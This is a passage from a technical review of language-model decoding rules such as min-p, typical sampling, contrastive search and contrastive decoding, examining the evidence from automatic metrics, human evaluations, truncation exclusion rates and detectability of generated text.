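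Nguyen and colleagues designed min-p mainly for high temperatures, which let poor tokens into the top-p set. One of their prompts says that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The model gave "light" a probability of 98.3% as the next word at temperature 1, but only 34.4% at temperature 3. At the higher temperature, top-p still allowed "water" and "a", while min-p kept only "light" and "sunlight". Min-p is less strict at high temperatures than it appears. Raising the temperature from 1 to $\tau$ takes the $\tau$-th root of every probability ratio, so a threshold of 0.1 times the top probability, applied afterwards, is equivalent to a threshold of $0.1^{\tau}$ times the top probability in the original distribution. At temperature 3, that is one thousandth of the top probability.

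Locally typical sampling starts from the observation that human text does not stay with the most predictable words. It assumes that a good token is about as surprising as the model expects the next token to be. The surprise of a token is $-\log p_\theta(v)$ and its expected value is the entropy $H$, so the rule ranks tokens by

$$\big|\,H+\log p_\theta(v)\,\big|$$

from smallest to largest, and keeps adding tokens until their probabilities sum to at least a chosen value $\pi$. Meister and colleagues include it among the rules they treat in a single framework. In the soup example $H$ is about 1.53. "Good" is closest to it with a surprise of 1.39, then "cold" with 1.90, and "hot" comes third with 0.92. With $\pi=0.35$ the rule keeps "good" and "cold" and discards "hot", the most probable word of all. This makes sense if predictable text is the problem, and none if improbable tokens are the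 only errors.

### Contrastive search penalises similarity to earlier text

The rules so far mostly deal with the tail of the distribution. Contrastive search instead tries to keep greedy search out of its loops. It takes the $k$ most probable tokens and chooses the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(v)=(1-a)\,p_\theta(v)-a\max_{j<t}\ \text{sim}(v,w_j)$$

The similarity between a candidate and an earlier token is the cosine of the angle between the network's internal vectors for them. It is near 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The rule subtracts only the candidate's highest similarity to any earlier token. Typical settings are $k=5$ and $a=0.6$. With these settings, a candidate with a probability of 0.50 and a similarity of 0.95 scores $0.4\times0.50-0.6\times0.95=-0.37$. A candidate with a probability of 0.20 and a similarity of 0.50 scores $0.08-0.30=-0.22$,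 so it ranks higher despite being less probable. At $a=0$ the rule is greedy search.

These settings give similarity a lot of weight. A candidate whose similarity is 0.45 higher, as in this example, needs a probability 0.675 higher to make up for it. The rule is deterministic, so it produces one text per prompt, and it can never choose a token outside the top $k$ at any step. It also assumes that similarity to earlier text signals degeneration. That is true of a looping passage, but not of a contract or a computer program, which has to repeat its terms exactly.

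The penalty works only if the internal vectors differ enough. If almost all of them point the same way, every candidate gets nearly the same penalty, so the choice depends mostly on probability. Earlier work had reported that GPT-2 has this problem and proposed extra training to spread the vectors out. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* checked 38 models covering 16 languages, with 117 million to 30 billion parameters. Only the small and medium English versions of GPT-2 had tightly bunched vectors, so the extra training was unnecessary for the rest.

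### Contrastive decoding compares a large model with a small one

Contrastive decoding is a different method, despite the similar name. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, start from the observation that small models repeat themselves and lose the topic even more often than large ones. If a small "amateur" model and a large "expert" both favour a token, that may be a shared bad habit. If only the expert favours it, the token may reflect something that the amateur never learned. The score is the difference in log-probability,

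$$\log p_{\text{expert}}(v)-\log p_{\text{amateur}}(v)$$

and beam search looks for the continuation with the highest total. One pairing used models of 13 billion and 125 million parameters from Meta's OPT family. In one example, the correct continuation "1961" had a probability of only 0.1 under the expert, but the contrast preferred it to the place names that greedy search kept repeating.

Scoring tokens only by the difference in log probability works poorly, because the ratio can be large even when both probabilities are negligible. In the same context, the expert assigned the token "NetMessage" a probability of $3\times10^{-9}$ and the amateur assigned it $8\times10^{-14}$, so it received the highest score of any token. Li and colleagues therefore consider only tokens whose probability under the expert is at least a tenth of that of the expert's most likely token. Min-p later used the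 same kind of cutoff as a standalone sampling rule.

The cutoff also protects easy choices that both models get right. After "unic", both give a probability of about 0.99 to the fragment that completes "unicorn", so the contrast is almost zero and a bad token could easily score higher. But whenever the expert's top token has a probability above about 0.91, no other token can reach a tenth of it. The fragment that completes "unicorn" is then the only candidate left, so its low score doesn't matter.

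## Do decoding heuristics make text more fluent and coherent?

Nearly every rule in the previous section was introduced with an experiment in which it beat earlier rules. Holtzman and colleagues found nucleus sampling better than top-k, and later papers found contrastive search, contrastive decoding and min-p better than nucleus sampling. These results don't establish steady progress, because the experiments used different models, settings and measures, and some measures favour one kind of rule almost by construction.

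### What the measures reward

In this literature, a fluent text is grammatical and flows naturally, and a coherent one stays on the topic of its prompt. Researchers ask people to judge both qualities, either by scoring passages one at a time or by choosing between two continuations of the same prompt. Choosing is easier for raters but shows little about how much better one continuation is. If every rater finds one continuation slightly better, it wins 100% of the comparisons, even though the two might be only a tenth of a point apart on a five-point scale.

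Human ratings are expensive, so most studies lean on automatic scores. The usual check for repetition is n-gram diversity, where an n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens:

$$\text{diversity}=\prod_{n=2}^{4}\frac{\text{number of distinct }n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of }n\text{-grams}}$$

A 20-token sentence repeated ten times contains only 20 distinct pairs among its 199 pairs of neighbouring tokens. The ratios for runs of three and four tokens are about the same, so the passage's score, which is the product of the three ratios, is roughly 0.001. The measure therefore detects loops, but a string of random words scores close to 1, so the score of human-written text is a better target than the maximum. *Decoding Decoded* (Garces Arias, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts that score at 0.93 for a mix of news, Wikipedia articles and fiction.

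Perplexity has the same problem. Holtzman and colleagues argued that a good decoding rule should produce text with the same perplexity as human text. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* instead introduced a "coherence" score on which higher is always better. The score is the average log-probability that a separate model gives to a continuation's tokens given the prompt, which equals the negative logarithm of their perplexity under that model.

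Repetitive loops are very predictable, so this measure gives the worst text the highest scores. With GPT-2 Large, beam search scored −0.46 and greedy search −0.58, ahead of contrastive search at −1.52 and nucleus sampling at −2.88. The paper attributes the two top scores to repetition, but it treats contrastive search's lead over nucleus sampling as a sign that contrastive search produces text that fits the prompt better. Some of that lead is probably automatic too, because contrastive search picks only from the five most probable tokens. Human text averages −2.74 in the data of Garces Arias and colleagues, close to the score for nucleus sampling.

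Li and colleagues use "coherence" differently, to mean the cosine similarity between a vector for the prompt and a vector for the continuation. On news articles with a 13-billion-parameter model, greedy search scored 0.65 on this measure and nucleus sampling 0.62. Text that repeats one sentence over and over can score well because it stays on topic.

MAUVE compares whole collections of texts. It uses a GPT-2 model to turn each human and each generated text into a vector, groups the vectors into clusters, and counts what share of each collection falls into each cluster. Call the human shares $P$ and the generated shares $Q$. For every mixture $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$ it computes the point

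$$\Big(e^{-c\,D(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\ e^{-c\,D(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\Big)$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence and $c$ is usually 5. As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1 the points trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it, which is 1 when the two sets of shares are identical.

MAUVE penalises missing variety as heavily as spurious text. Suppose people write equal amounts of news and fiction, and these form two clusters. A generator that writes only flawless news has a MAUVE of about 0.28. A generator gets the same score if people write only news and half of its output is a kind of nonsense that no person writes. This favours sampling rules over rules that steer every text the same way. MAUVE is less useful for checking whether a text makes sense, because a story that contradicts itself can land in the same cluster as one that does not.

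MAUVE scores from different papers are also hard to compare. For locally typical sampling with the same nominal setting, *Contrastive Search Is What You Need* reports about 0.50 with GPT-2 Large on web pages, while Li and colleagues report 0.84 to 0.91 with GPT-2 XL on news, Wikipedia and stories. The differences in models and texts are probably too small to explain this gap.

### The first human evaluations

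Holtzman and colleagues tested nucleus sampling with a score called HUSE, which combines human judgement with a check on variety. For each decoding rule, twenty people rated how typical each of 200 passages seemed. The researchers then tested whether a classifier could distinguish human passages from generated ones using only these ratings and the probability the model gave each passage. A score near 1 means that the classifier could not tell them apart.

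Nucleus sampling with $p=0.95$ scored 0.97, a temperature of 0.9 scored 0.79 and plain sampling scored 0.67. Top-k sampling scored 0.94 with $k=640$ but 0.19 with $k=40$, a value much closer to those people used at the time. Changing $k$ from 640 to 40 made a far larger difference than switching from nucleus sampling to top-k with $k=640$.

These scores are for modified versions of both truncation rules. The unmodified rules scored almost zero, even though raters favoured their text, because the rules give zero probability to so many tokens. The researchers therefore generated the passages from a mixture of 90% truncated distribution and 10% original distribution. With $p=0.95$, fewer than 5% of draws from the original distribution fall outside the nucleus, so the mixture produces on average less than one such token per 200-token passage, compared with up to ten for plain sampling. The quality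 ratings should therefore carry over to ordinary nucleus sampling, but the variety is partly due to the mixture, since ordinary nucleus sampling can't produce those tokens at all.

Li and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose between a continuation produced by contrastive decoding and one produced by nucleus sampling. The table gives the percentage who preferred each rule's continuations, and the rest saw no difference.

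| Texts and model | More coherent: contrastive / nucleus | More fluent: contrastive / nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, GPT-2 XL | 71.4 / 20.2 | 54.8 / 36.9 |
| Wikipedia, OPT-13B | 55.6 / 24.2 | 41.9 / 38.4 |
| News, GPT-2 XL | 70.8 / 25.0 | 58.3 / 29.7 |
| News, OPT-13B | 58.5 / 19.5 | 51.8 / 35.9 |
| Stories, GPT-2 XL | 63.6 / 31.8 | 40.4 / 49.0 |
| Stories, OPT-13B | 61.6 / 28.3 | 44.9 / 25.8 |

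The advantage in coherence is large and consistent. The advantage in fluency is smaller, and raters found GPT-2 XL's stories more fluent with nucleus sampling. On Wikipedia and news, the coherence advantage was smaller with the larger model. We would expect this if larger models drift off topic less and so leave less to correct, but two models are weak evidence of a trend. The GPT-2 XL stories were also less varied than those from nucleus sampling, with an n-gram diversity of 0.83 compared with 0.94.

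The evaluation of contrastive search used GPT-2 Large and 200 openings of web documents. Five graders chose between continuations, weighing coherence, fluency and informativeness in one overall judgement. Each decoding rule used the settings that gave it the best MAUVE on separate data.

| Rule | Diversity | MAUVE | Graders preferring contrastive search / this text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive search | 92.5 | 87.3 | – |
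| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 93.6 | 87.9 | 64.2% / 20.3% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 91.3 | 89.6 | 68.7% / 16.6% |
| Typical, 0.95 | 88.0 | 49.8 | 71.2% / 13.5% |
| Human text | – | – | 19.9% / 22.2% |

Contrastive search, nucleus sampling and top-k got similar MAUVE scores, but the graders strongly preferred contrastive search. Perhaps MAUVE doesn't capture topic drift within a passage, which the graders noticed. The graders, who saw one pair at a time, may also have missed differences between collections of text. Garces Arias and colleagues mention the opposite mismatch in DoubleExp, a variant of contrastive search that scores high on MAUVE but that human evaluators consistently rejected. MAUVE scores evidently can't substitute for human preferences between decoding rules.

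The near tie with human text is the most surprising result in the table, given that GPT-2 Large has under a billion parameters. No passage was longer than 200 tokens. The same paper repeated the test in 16 languages and reported ties with human text in 12 of them, but those passages were at most 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for the text to become incoherent. Neither human comparison included greedy search, beam search or plain sampling.

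### Why later studies were less favourable

Garces Arias and colleagues ran a much wider comparison of settings. They took seven models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, gave them openings from news, Wikipedia and fiction, and generated 256-token continuations under 60 combinations of rule and setting. These are some of the averages over all models and texts:

| Setting | Diversity | MAUVE | Average log-probability |
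|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 93.3 | 100 | −2.74 |
| Beam search, 3 texts at once | 12.8 | 25.3 | −0.72 |
| Contrastive search, k = 5, a = 0.6 | 69.9 | 73.8 | −1.62 |
| Contrastive search, k = 50, a = 1.0 | 88.0 | 11.3 | −5.76 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 79.9 | 85.3 | −2.23 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 87.6 | 90.1 | −2.21 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 88.4 | 90.9 | −2.48 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 93.3 | 91.2 | −3.07 |

The two temperature settings come closest to human text in every column, and they also nominally change the model distribution least. Garces Arias and colleagues nevertheless recommend contrastive search with moderate settings, along with an adaptive version that adjusts its penalty to the model's uncertainty. They rank rules partly by QText, the harmonic mean of diversity, MAUVE and a rescaled log-probability. The rescaled log-probability is again higher for predictable text. Working backwards from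 the averages, it is about 0.73 for human text and about 0.85 for adaptive contrastive search. The adaptive rule has the highest QText, 85.7, but that score comes from a single model, while the other rules' scores are averages over seven.

The averages help explain why contrastive search did so well in 2022, since settings that suited GPT-2 don't necessarily suit its successors. With $k=5$ and $a=0.6$, GPT-2 Large had a diversity of 92.5, but the seven models average 69.9. Llama 3 in particular kept repeating itself.

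In the study's small human evaluation, five native English speakers ranked 39 continuations of one prompt from each type of text. On the fiction prompt, contrastive search with the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model received 97.5 out of 100 with $k=10$ and $a=0.4$, but 2.5 with $k=50$ and $a=0.8$. Top-p with $p=0.95$ was among the top five for all three prompts. Three prompts are too few to show which of the good settings are better than others, but the rankings leave little doubt about which settings are bad.

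Contrastive search scored much lower in a different set of 300 public ratings. *The Truncation Blind Spot*, by Garcés Arias and colleagues, reports average ratings of 2.00 for beam search, 2.30 for contrastive search and 3.26 for human text on a scale from 1 to 5. Contrastive search therefore closes about a quarter of the gap in average rating between beam search and human text.

This result conflicts with the 2022 study only on human text, which tied with contrastive search in 2022 but scored almost a full point higher here. The 2022 graders preferred contrastive search to nucleus sampling, and the three averages don't contradict that. The form of the question may explain some of the conflict, since graders who are allowed to answer "neutral" (as 57.9% did) can overlook differences that show up on a numerical scale. The models, raters and settings also differed. The 2022 study used one setting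 chosen for its model, so if the 300 ratings cover a range of settings, the poor ones will have lowered the average for contrastive search.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p produces both better and more varied text than other sampling rules, especially at high temperatures. Their paper had the 18th-highest review score at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalyzed the results in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that the data did not support the claim.

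The human study used stories that Llama 3 70B wrote for the prompt "Write me a creative story?" The 54 participants who passed attention checks rated sets of three stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. The stories were sampled at three temperatures and two strengths of truncation. The first version of the paper compared min-p only with top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues found that participants had also rated stories sampled without truncation, and that the paper had left out these ratings, which made up a third of the total.

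They also objected to the statistics. The paper had pooled all conditions in one test, which found a significant advantage for min-p over top-p. In half of those conditions top-p had $p=0.1$. Such a low value usually leaves only the most probable token, so the rule is close to greedy search and its three stories come out much alike. At temperature 1 they received 2.40 for diversity, while min-p's received 5.83. This says little about top-p as people use it, and Nguyen and colleagues themselves later described these settings as experimental. The other half of the study gives a better picture (quality first, then diversity):

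| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.96 / 7.66 | 7.67 / 7.04 | 8.02 / 7.74 |
| 2 | 7.85 / 7.57 | 7.75 / 7.66 | 7.98 / 7.96 |
| 3 | 6.83 / 7.43 | 7.11 / 7.49 | 7.57 / 7.66 |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested min-p's lead in each of the 12 comparisons, and five leads were significant at the 5% level. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, only min-p's lead in quality over untruncated sampling at temperature 3 remained significant. Min-p may still have a small advantage, since it led in all 12 comparisons and a lack of significance doesn't prove that the rules are equal.

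But this study could hardly have detected a small advantage, because all participants read the same stories, and adding raters can't average out the luck of which three stories the model wrote. Sampling without truncation at temperature 1 was rated twice, once alongside each strength of truncation, which happens to show how much the scores for a single policy can vary. Its quality scores were 7.96 and 7.55, and its diversity scores were 7.66 and 7.08. These gaps are several times larger than min-p's lead over untruncated sampling at that temperature.

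The untruncated column's score at temperature 3 is also odd. Participants gave these stories 6.83 out of 10, but a model that samples from its full vocabulary at that temperature should produce gibberish. In the paper's own tests, Llama 3.1 70B solved 0.08% of school maths problems that way. Nguyen and colleagues found that the software had applied temperature after truncation instead of before, which softens the effect of a high temperature, but that can't explain the score of a rule that doesn't truncate. A default truncation setting in the software would explain it, but neither paper establishes that there was one.

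In a revised version of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings, withdrew a claim about min-p's popularity that rested on a faulty search, and ran a second human study with different software, more usual settings for top-p, complete stories and a new rubric. In their view, the new study reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues read its data differently. Min-p beat the other rules in some conditions, but it scored lower in those conditions than it did at lower temperatures. A user who wants the best stories would choose a lower temperature, where min-p had no clear advantage.

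The automatic tests raise the same question of what to hold fixed. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Mistral 7B at temperature 1.5 solved 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. Greedy search solved 39.4%. Min-p limits the damage from a high temperature, but on this task there is no reason to choose one. (The paper also uses GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Most of Mistral 7B's scores there lie between 22% and 29%, too close to the 25% expected from guessing to show much.)

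Schaeffer and colleagues then gave every rule the same amount of tuning. They ran GSM8K on nine model families and sizes, before and after post-training, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. Top-k, top-p and min-p each had six settings. For each rule and every $N$ up to 100, they drew $N$ random combinations of temperature and setting and kept the best score. They repeated this 150 times and averaged the best scores. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. After Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that the prompts had the wrong format for most of the models, a second run gave nearly the same result, with min-p ahead for 2 of 12 models.

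Equal tuning matters because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Nguyen and colleagues report AlpacaEval results for 13 min-p settings, with GPT-4 Turbo judging creative writing against untruncated sampling at temperature 1. Each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If all 13 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would still be about 3 points above its true level on average. The highest-scoring min-p setting, which used temperature 1.5, won 56.5% of its comparisons. A rerun with a different random seed won 52.9%, and the best top-p setting won 51.3%.

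Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing decoding rules at fixed temperatures because users often choose a temperature first. Some of their evidence does not depend on fixing the temperature. They tried 20 settings each of min-p and top-p on GSM8K with Mistral 7B, and min-p reached better combinations of accuracy and variety among the correct answers. They also cite a creative-writing test by Ilya Gusev, in which min-p at temperature 1.5 scored 62 and a baseline at temperature 1 scored 51.5.

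Min-p is clearly better than top-p at temperatures of 1.5 or more, but its advantage is unproven and probably small when the temperature can be chosen freely. The experiment that gave the rules equal tuning used maths problems, so it can't settle the question for stories. Nobody in the dispute has tuned the rules equally and then had people judge a large number of stories.

### When a rule helps, and how to find out

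The evidence for truncation is strongest for older models writing long passages. GPT-2's untruncated samples had enough errors that removing improbable tokens brought the text closer to human writing by both perplexity and HUSE. Newer results suggest a smaller benefit. In the seven-model comparison, sampling at temperature 1.0 matched human text about as well as top-p did, and readers rated Llama 3 70B's stories almost the same whether they were sampled with min-p or without truncation at temperature 1. Both comparisons may understate the effect of truncation if software defaults truncated the supposedly untruncated text.

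Decoding rules make text worse when their settings give the model's probabilities too little or too much influence. At $a=1$, contrastive search ignores probability within the top $k$ and picks the candidate that least resembles the earlier text. With $k=50$, this produced tokens with a typical probability of about 0.3% and text with a MAUVE score of 11. Tight truncation gives the probabilities too much influence. When Holtzman and colleagues combined top-k at $k=40$ with a temperature of 0.7, a common choice then, 8.9% of passages ended in a loop, compared with 0.4% for nucleus sampling.

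The best decoding rule also depends on the task. Beam search is among the worst rules for open-ended writing, but in the translation tests of *Contrastive Search Is What You Need* it slightly beat contrastive search on some measures. Contrastive decoding is better suited to open-ended writing than to summarising, where Li and colleagues found that it did worse than ordinary beam search. In summarising, the small model's most probable outputs are good ones, so there is little reason to avoid them.

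A fair comparison would give each rule the same tuning budget, with temperature included, choose the settings on one set of prompts and report results on another. It would include plain sampling and make sure that no software default interferes. It would also spread its ratings over many texts. With $m$ texts and $r$ raters for each, the variance of a rule's average rating is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{m\,r}$$

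where the two $\sigma$s describe how much texts differ in quality and how much raters differ over the same text. If both are one point, 54 ratings of a single text give a standard error of about 1.0, while one rating each of 54 texts gives 0.19. Extra raters reduce only the second term.

Raters should also see several outputs for the same prompt, as they did in the min-p study, because they cannot judge variety from a single passage.

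## What learned behaviour do decoding heuristics remove?

Researchers measure what truncation makes impossible by checking how much human text a generation policy could have produced. They roughly agree on how much truncation removes, but disagree about how much of the removed material the model had got right.

### Trading recall for precision

Meister and colleagues describe truncation as a trade of recall for precision. Precision is the share of a generator's output that is acceptable, and recall is the share of acceptable text that it can produce. To apply these ideas to next-token distributions, let $p^*$ be the distribution of human text in some context and $\tilde p$ the model's distribution after the decoding rule has changed it. The forward and reverse cross-entropies are

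$$H(p^*,\tilde p)=-\sum_v p^*(v)\log\tilde p(v),\qquad H(\tilde p,p^*)=-\sum_v\tilde p(v)\log p^*(v)$$

Forward cross-entropy, like forward KL divergence, averages over the tokens that people write, so it is high when the policy gives those tokens little probability (low recall). Reverse cross-entropy averages over the tokens that the policy produces, so it is high when people rarely write those tokens (low precision).

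Perplexity on human text rises with the average of $-\log\tilde p$, so it is infinite if a rule has set the probability of even one token in the text to zero, however well the policy predicts the rest. This is correct but nearly useless for comparing rules, because a policy that excludes one token in a thousand gets the same score as one that excludes half of them. Meister and colleagues therefore add $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ to every probability and rescale. With GPT-2's vocabulary, $-\log\tilde p$ for each excluded token is then about 13.9 instead of infinity. That value depends on $\varepsilon$, though the trends they found held for other choices of $\varepsilon$.

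They applied temperature, top-k, top-p, eta-sampling and locally typical sampling, each at many settings, to two sizes of GPT-2 and to GPT-Neo, a similar open model. Because $p^*$ is unknown, they approximated it with the predictions of GPT-J, a larger open model, then repeated the comparison with the token that actually came next. Stricter settings generally raised the forward cross-entropy and lowered the reverse one, as the trade-off predicts. Intermediate settings had the best MAUVE scores. MAUVE penalises both nonsense and missing variety, so we would expect this result if mild truncation removes mostly errors and stricter truncation removes more and more good text.

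A decoding rule can lower reverse cross-entropy without correcting anything. Suppose the probabilities in the soup example are exactly those of human writers. Plain sampling is then perfect, with a reverse cross-entropy of 1.53. Top-k with $k=3$ lowers it to 1.25 and greedy search to 0.92, although both rules move away from the correct distribution. Reverse KL divergence avoids this problem by subtracting the entropy of $\tilde p$. It is 0 for plain sampling, 0.22 for top-k and 0.92 for greedy search. In the experiments, lower reverse KL divergence from GPT-J went with higher MAUVE (rank correlations between −0.73 and −0.80), while reverse cross-entropy had almost no correlation with MAUVE. Precision alone evidently does not make a collection of texts resemble human writing. The study had no human ratings, and GPT-J may share some errors with the smaller models.

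Temperature never sets a probability to zero, so the loss of recall it causes can be measured without smoothing. Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature in steps from 1 to 0.8 and found that the log loss on human text rose as the entropy of the generated text fell. The two matched at a similar temperature for small and large models, so larger models seem to need about the same correction when they generate, even though they predict human text better.

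### How many human words become unreachable

The exclusion rate that Garcés Arias and colleagues use measures lost recall more directly. To compute it, they feed a human text to a model and check at each position whether the decoding rule would have kept the writer's token. If $A_t$ is the set of tokens that survive at position $t$, the rate for a text $w_1,\dots,w_T$ is

$$R=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\,[\,w_t\notin A_t\,]$$

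where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They call the excluded human choices the truncation blind spot. The table gives average rates, in per cent, for five open models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters.

| Setting | Fiction | News | Wikipedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 49.5 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 49.5 |
| k = 10 | 18.1 | 15.7 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| k = 50 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 8.1 |
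| p = 0.8 | 15.0 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 15.6 |
| p = 0.9 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| p = 0.95 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Writers choose the model's top token, which greedy search (top-k with $k=1$) would pick, about half the time, but they sometimes choose tokens ranked far lower. The median rank of a human token is between 1 and 2, but the mean is about 50 for news and 155 for Wikipedia. Top-k excludes the most human tokens on Wikipedia, which has a specialised vocabulary, whereas top-p excludes the most on news. This is probably because news is the most predictable of the three kinds of text, and top-p keeps the fewest tokens where the model is confident.

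The models had probably seen much of the fiction and Wikipedia text in training, so the rates for unfamiliar text may be higher. Garcés Arias and colleagues also tested a news passage from January 2026, written after all the models' training data ended. Setting $k=10$ excluded 24.6% of the passage's tokens with GPT2-XL and 14.8% with the newer Qwen2-7B. One passage can't establish a general rate, but it shows that tokens can be excluded even when the models haven't memorised the text.

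Small rates per token can add up over a passage. At $k=50$, if exclusions were independent, the chance that a 100-token human passage contains none would be

$$(1-0.081)^{100}\approx 0.0002$$

The same calculation gives about 2% for $p=0.95$ and 45% for $p=0.99$. These figures are only illustrations, because exclusions need not be independent. For example, a passage full of technical terms may contain dozens while a formulaic one contains none. In the most extreme case, 8.1% of passages would consist entirely of excluded tokens and the other 91.9% would be fully reachable. We can't determine from the average rate alone where real text lies between independence and this extreme.

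An unreachable passage matters little if the policy can still produce the same sentence with "begin" in place of "start". Replacing a name or a number is more serious, so it matters which words the rules exclude. Garcés Arias and colleagues examined this with three smaller GPT-2 models and 600 passages. At $k=10$, the rule excluded 42.4% of tokens in content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, names and numerals) and 12.0% of tokens in function words such as "the" and "of". At $k=50$, the rates were 24.4% and 2.7%. The rate for numerals at $k=10$ was 47.7%, about the same as for other content words.

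Some of this difference is unavoidable because English has only a few hundred function words. A list of fifty candidates can include most of the function words that fit a given position, while thousands of nouns may fit. The analysis also doesn't control for word frequency, and it counts a long word several times if the tokenizer splits it. Still, it shows that the loss is in the words that carry most of a text's subject matter.

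### Probability floors keep more with fewer candidates

A second analysis of the same five models also covered typical sampling and the two rules that set a probability floor (epsilon- and eta-sampling). Its rates for top-k and top-p differ slightly from those above.

| Rule | Human tokens excluded | Tokens kept, on average | Probability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.8% | 10 | 82% |
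| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% | 50 | 92% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 86 | 92% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4.7% | 211 | 96% |
| Typical, 0.95 | 4.7% | 212 | 96% |
| Typical, 0.2 | 54.9% | 8 | 46% |
| Epsilon, 0.0003 | 4.2% | 91 | 96% |
| Epsilon, 0.0009 | 6.7% | 44 | 94% |
| Eta, 0.0009 | 5.3% | 89 | 95% |

Garcés Arias and colleagues emphasise that epsilon-sampling at 0.0003 excludes less than half as many human tokens as top-p at 0.9, with about the same number of candidates. But epsilon-sampling also keeps more of the probability, at 96%. Top-p at 0.95 keeps the same share and excludes 4.7% of human tokens, only half a percentage point more than epsilon-sampling. The main advantage of epsilon-sampling in that comparison is that it needs 91 candidates instead of 211.

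By construction, no other rule keeps more probability, on average, than a fixed floor that keeps the same average number of candidates. If a rule keeps a token with probability 0.0001 in one context and discards a token with probability 0.01 in another, swapping the two increases the average probability kept without changing the average number of candidates. Repeating such swaps until every kept token is more probable than every discarded one turns the rule into a fixed floor. Fewer candidates should mean fewer absurd ones, but the exclusion rate doesn't measure how good the generated text is.

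### Traces of truncation in the text

A policy that avoids improbable words leaves a statistical pattern in its output. *GLTR* (2019) used this pattern to detect generated text, with tests based on the probability and rank of each word. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito and Callison-Burch, 2019) compared top-k, nucleus and untruncated sampling. It concluded that improvements in decoding rules had mainly made generated text harder for people to recognise, while introducing abnormalities that made automatic detection easier. *DetectGPT* (2023) also found that top-p sampling at 0.96 and top-k sampling at 40 made detection easier on average.

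Detection studies usually report an AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5. Garcés Arias and colleagues generated 1.86 million texts with six open models and trained simple classifiers on only two features of each text, its average log-probability under a separate model and its n-gram diversity. The average AUC was about 0.97. It fell from 0.988 to 0.924 as $k$ rose from 1 to 15, and from 0.978 to 0.935 as $p$ rose from 0.6 to 0.95. A classifier trained only on GPT2-XL's output did almost as well on text from five newer models as classifiers trained on those models' output.

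Excluded tokens may not be the cause of this. A low temperature also makes text more predictable, without excluding any tokens. The large experiment can't separate the causes, because the software's default settings added further truncation. Garcés Arias and colleagues therefore generated new text with two of the models, applying one rule at a time. With Qwen2-7B, text was always harder to detect when the settings excluded fewer human tokens. The loosest floor excluded 4.1% of human tokens, compared with 9.2% for nucleus sampling, and its AUC was 0.14 to 0.16 lower, depending on the classifier.

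GPT2-XL's results were mixed. The same floor cut exclusion from 9.2% to 6.1%, but the AUC fell by 0.105 with one classifier and rose by 0.011 with the other. An eta setting excluded slightly fewer human tokens than nucleus sampling, but its text was easier to detect with both classifiers. Perhaps GPT2-XL has more errors in its tail, so a looser rule lets in nonsense that also looks unlike human text. The link between exclusion and detectability is plausible, but two models with different results are not enough to establish it.

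Detectors can also fail completely when the decoding rule changes. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, generated text from 2,000 prompts with Llama-3.2-3B at 37 settings and saw AUC drop from nearly 1 to 0.01 in some cases. At 0.01, the detector still separates human from machine texts almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed. Many detectors rely on human writing being more surprising than machine writing, and a high temperature or a strong penalty on repeated words can reverse that difference.

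In the same texts, truncation reduced vocabulary diversity as measured by MTLD, which is roughly the number of words a text runs before distinct words fall below 72% of the total. Human texts averaged 94.6. Common truncation settings made the vocabulary more repetitive than that, with top-p scoring 69.8 at $p=0.9$ and 83.7 at $p=0.95$, and top-k scoring 75.7 at $k=50$. Plain sampling made it too varied, at 121.4, partly because nonsense contains many new words. A very loose eta setting came closest to the human average, at 93.5, although a text can match human MTLD without making sense.

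When a decoding heuristic removes variety from a model's output, later models trained on that output can lose it too. In *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026), a GPT-2 model was repeatedly trained on its own output, sampled with top-p at 0.8. The collision entropy of its words, which depends on how often two randomly drawn words are the same, fell from 6.85 to 5.59 bits, equivalent to a drop from about 115 equally common words to 48. Perplexity on real text rose from 50 to 2,189. Plain sampling instead raised collision entropy to 7.58 bits. The best results came from top-p at 0.95 with 10% real text mixed into each round, where perplexity rose only to 82.

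### Was the model right about the tail?

In every row of the table comparing rules, the share of human tokens excluded is within one percentage point of the share of the model's probability removed. For example, top-k at $k=10$ removes 18% of the model's probability and excludes 18.8% of human tokens. We would expect this if the model had given the tail the right total probability, though the probabilities of individual tokens could still be wrong.

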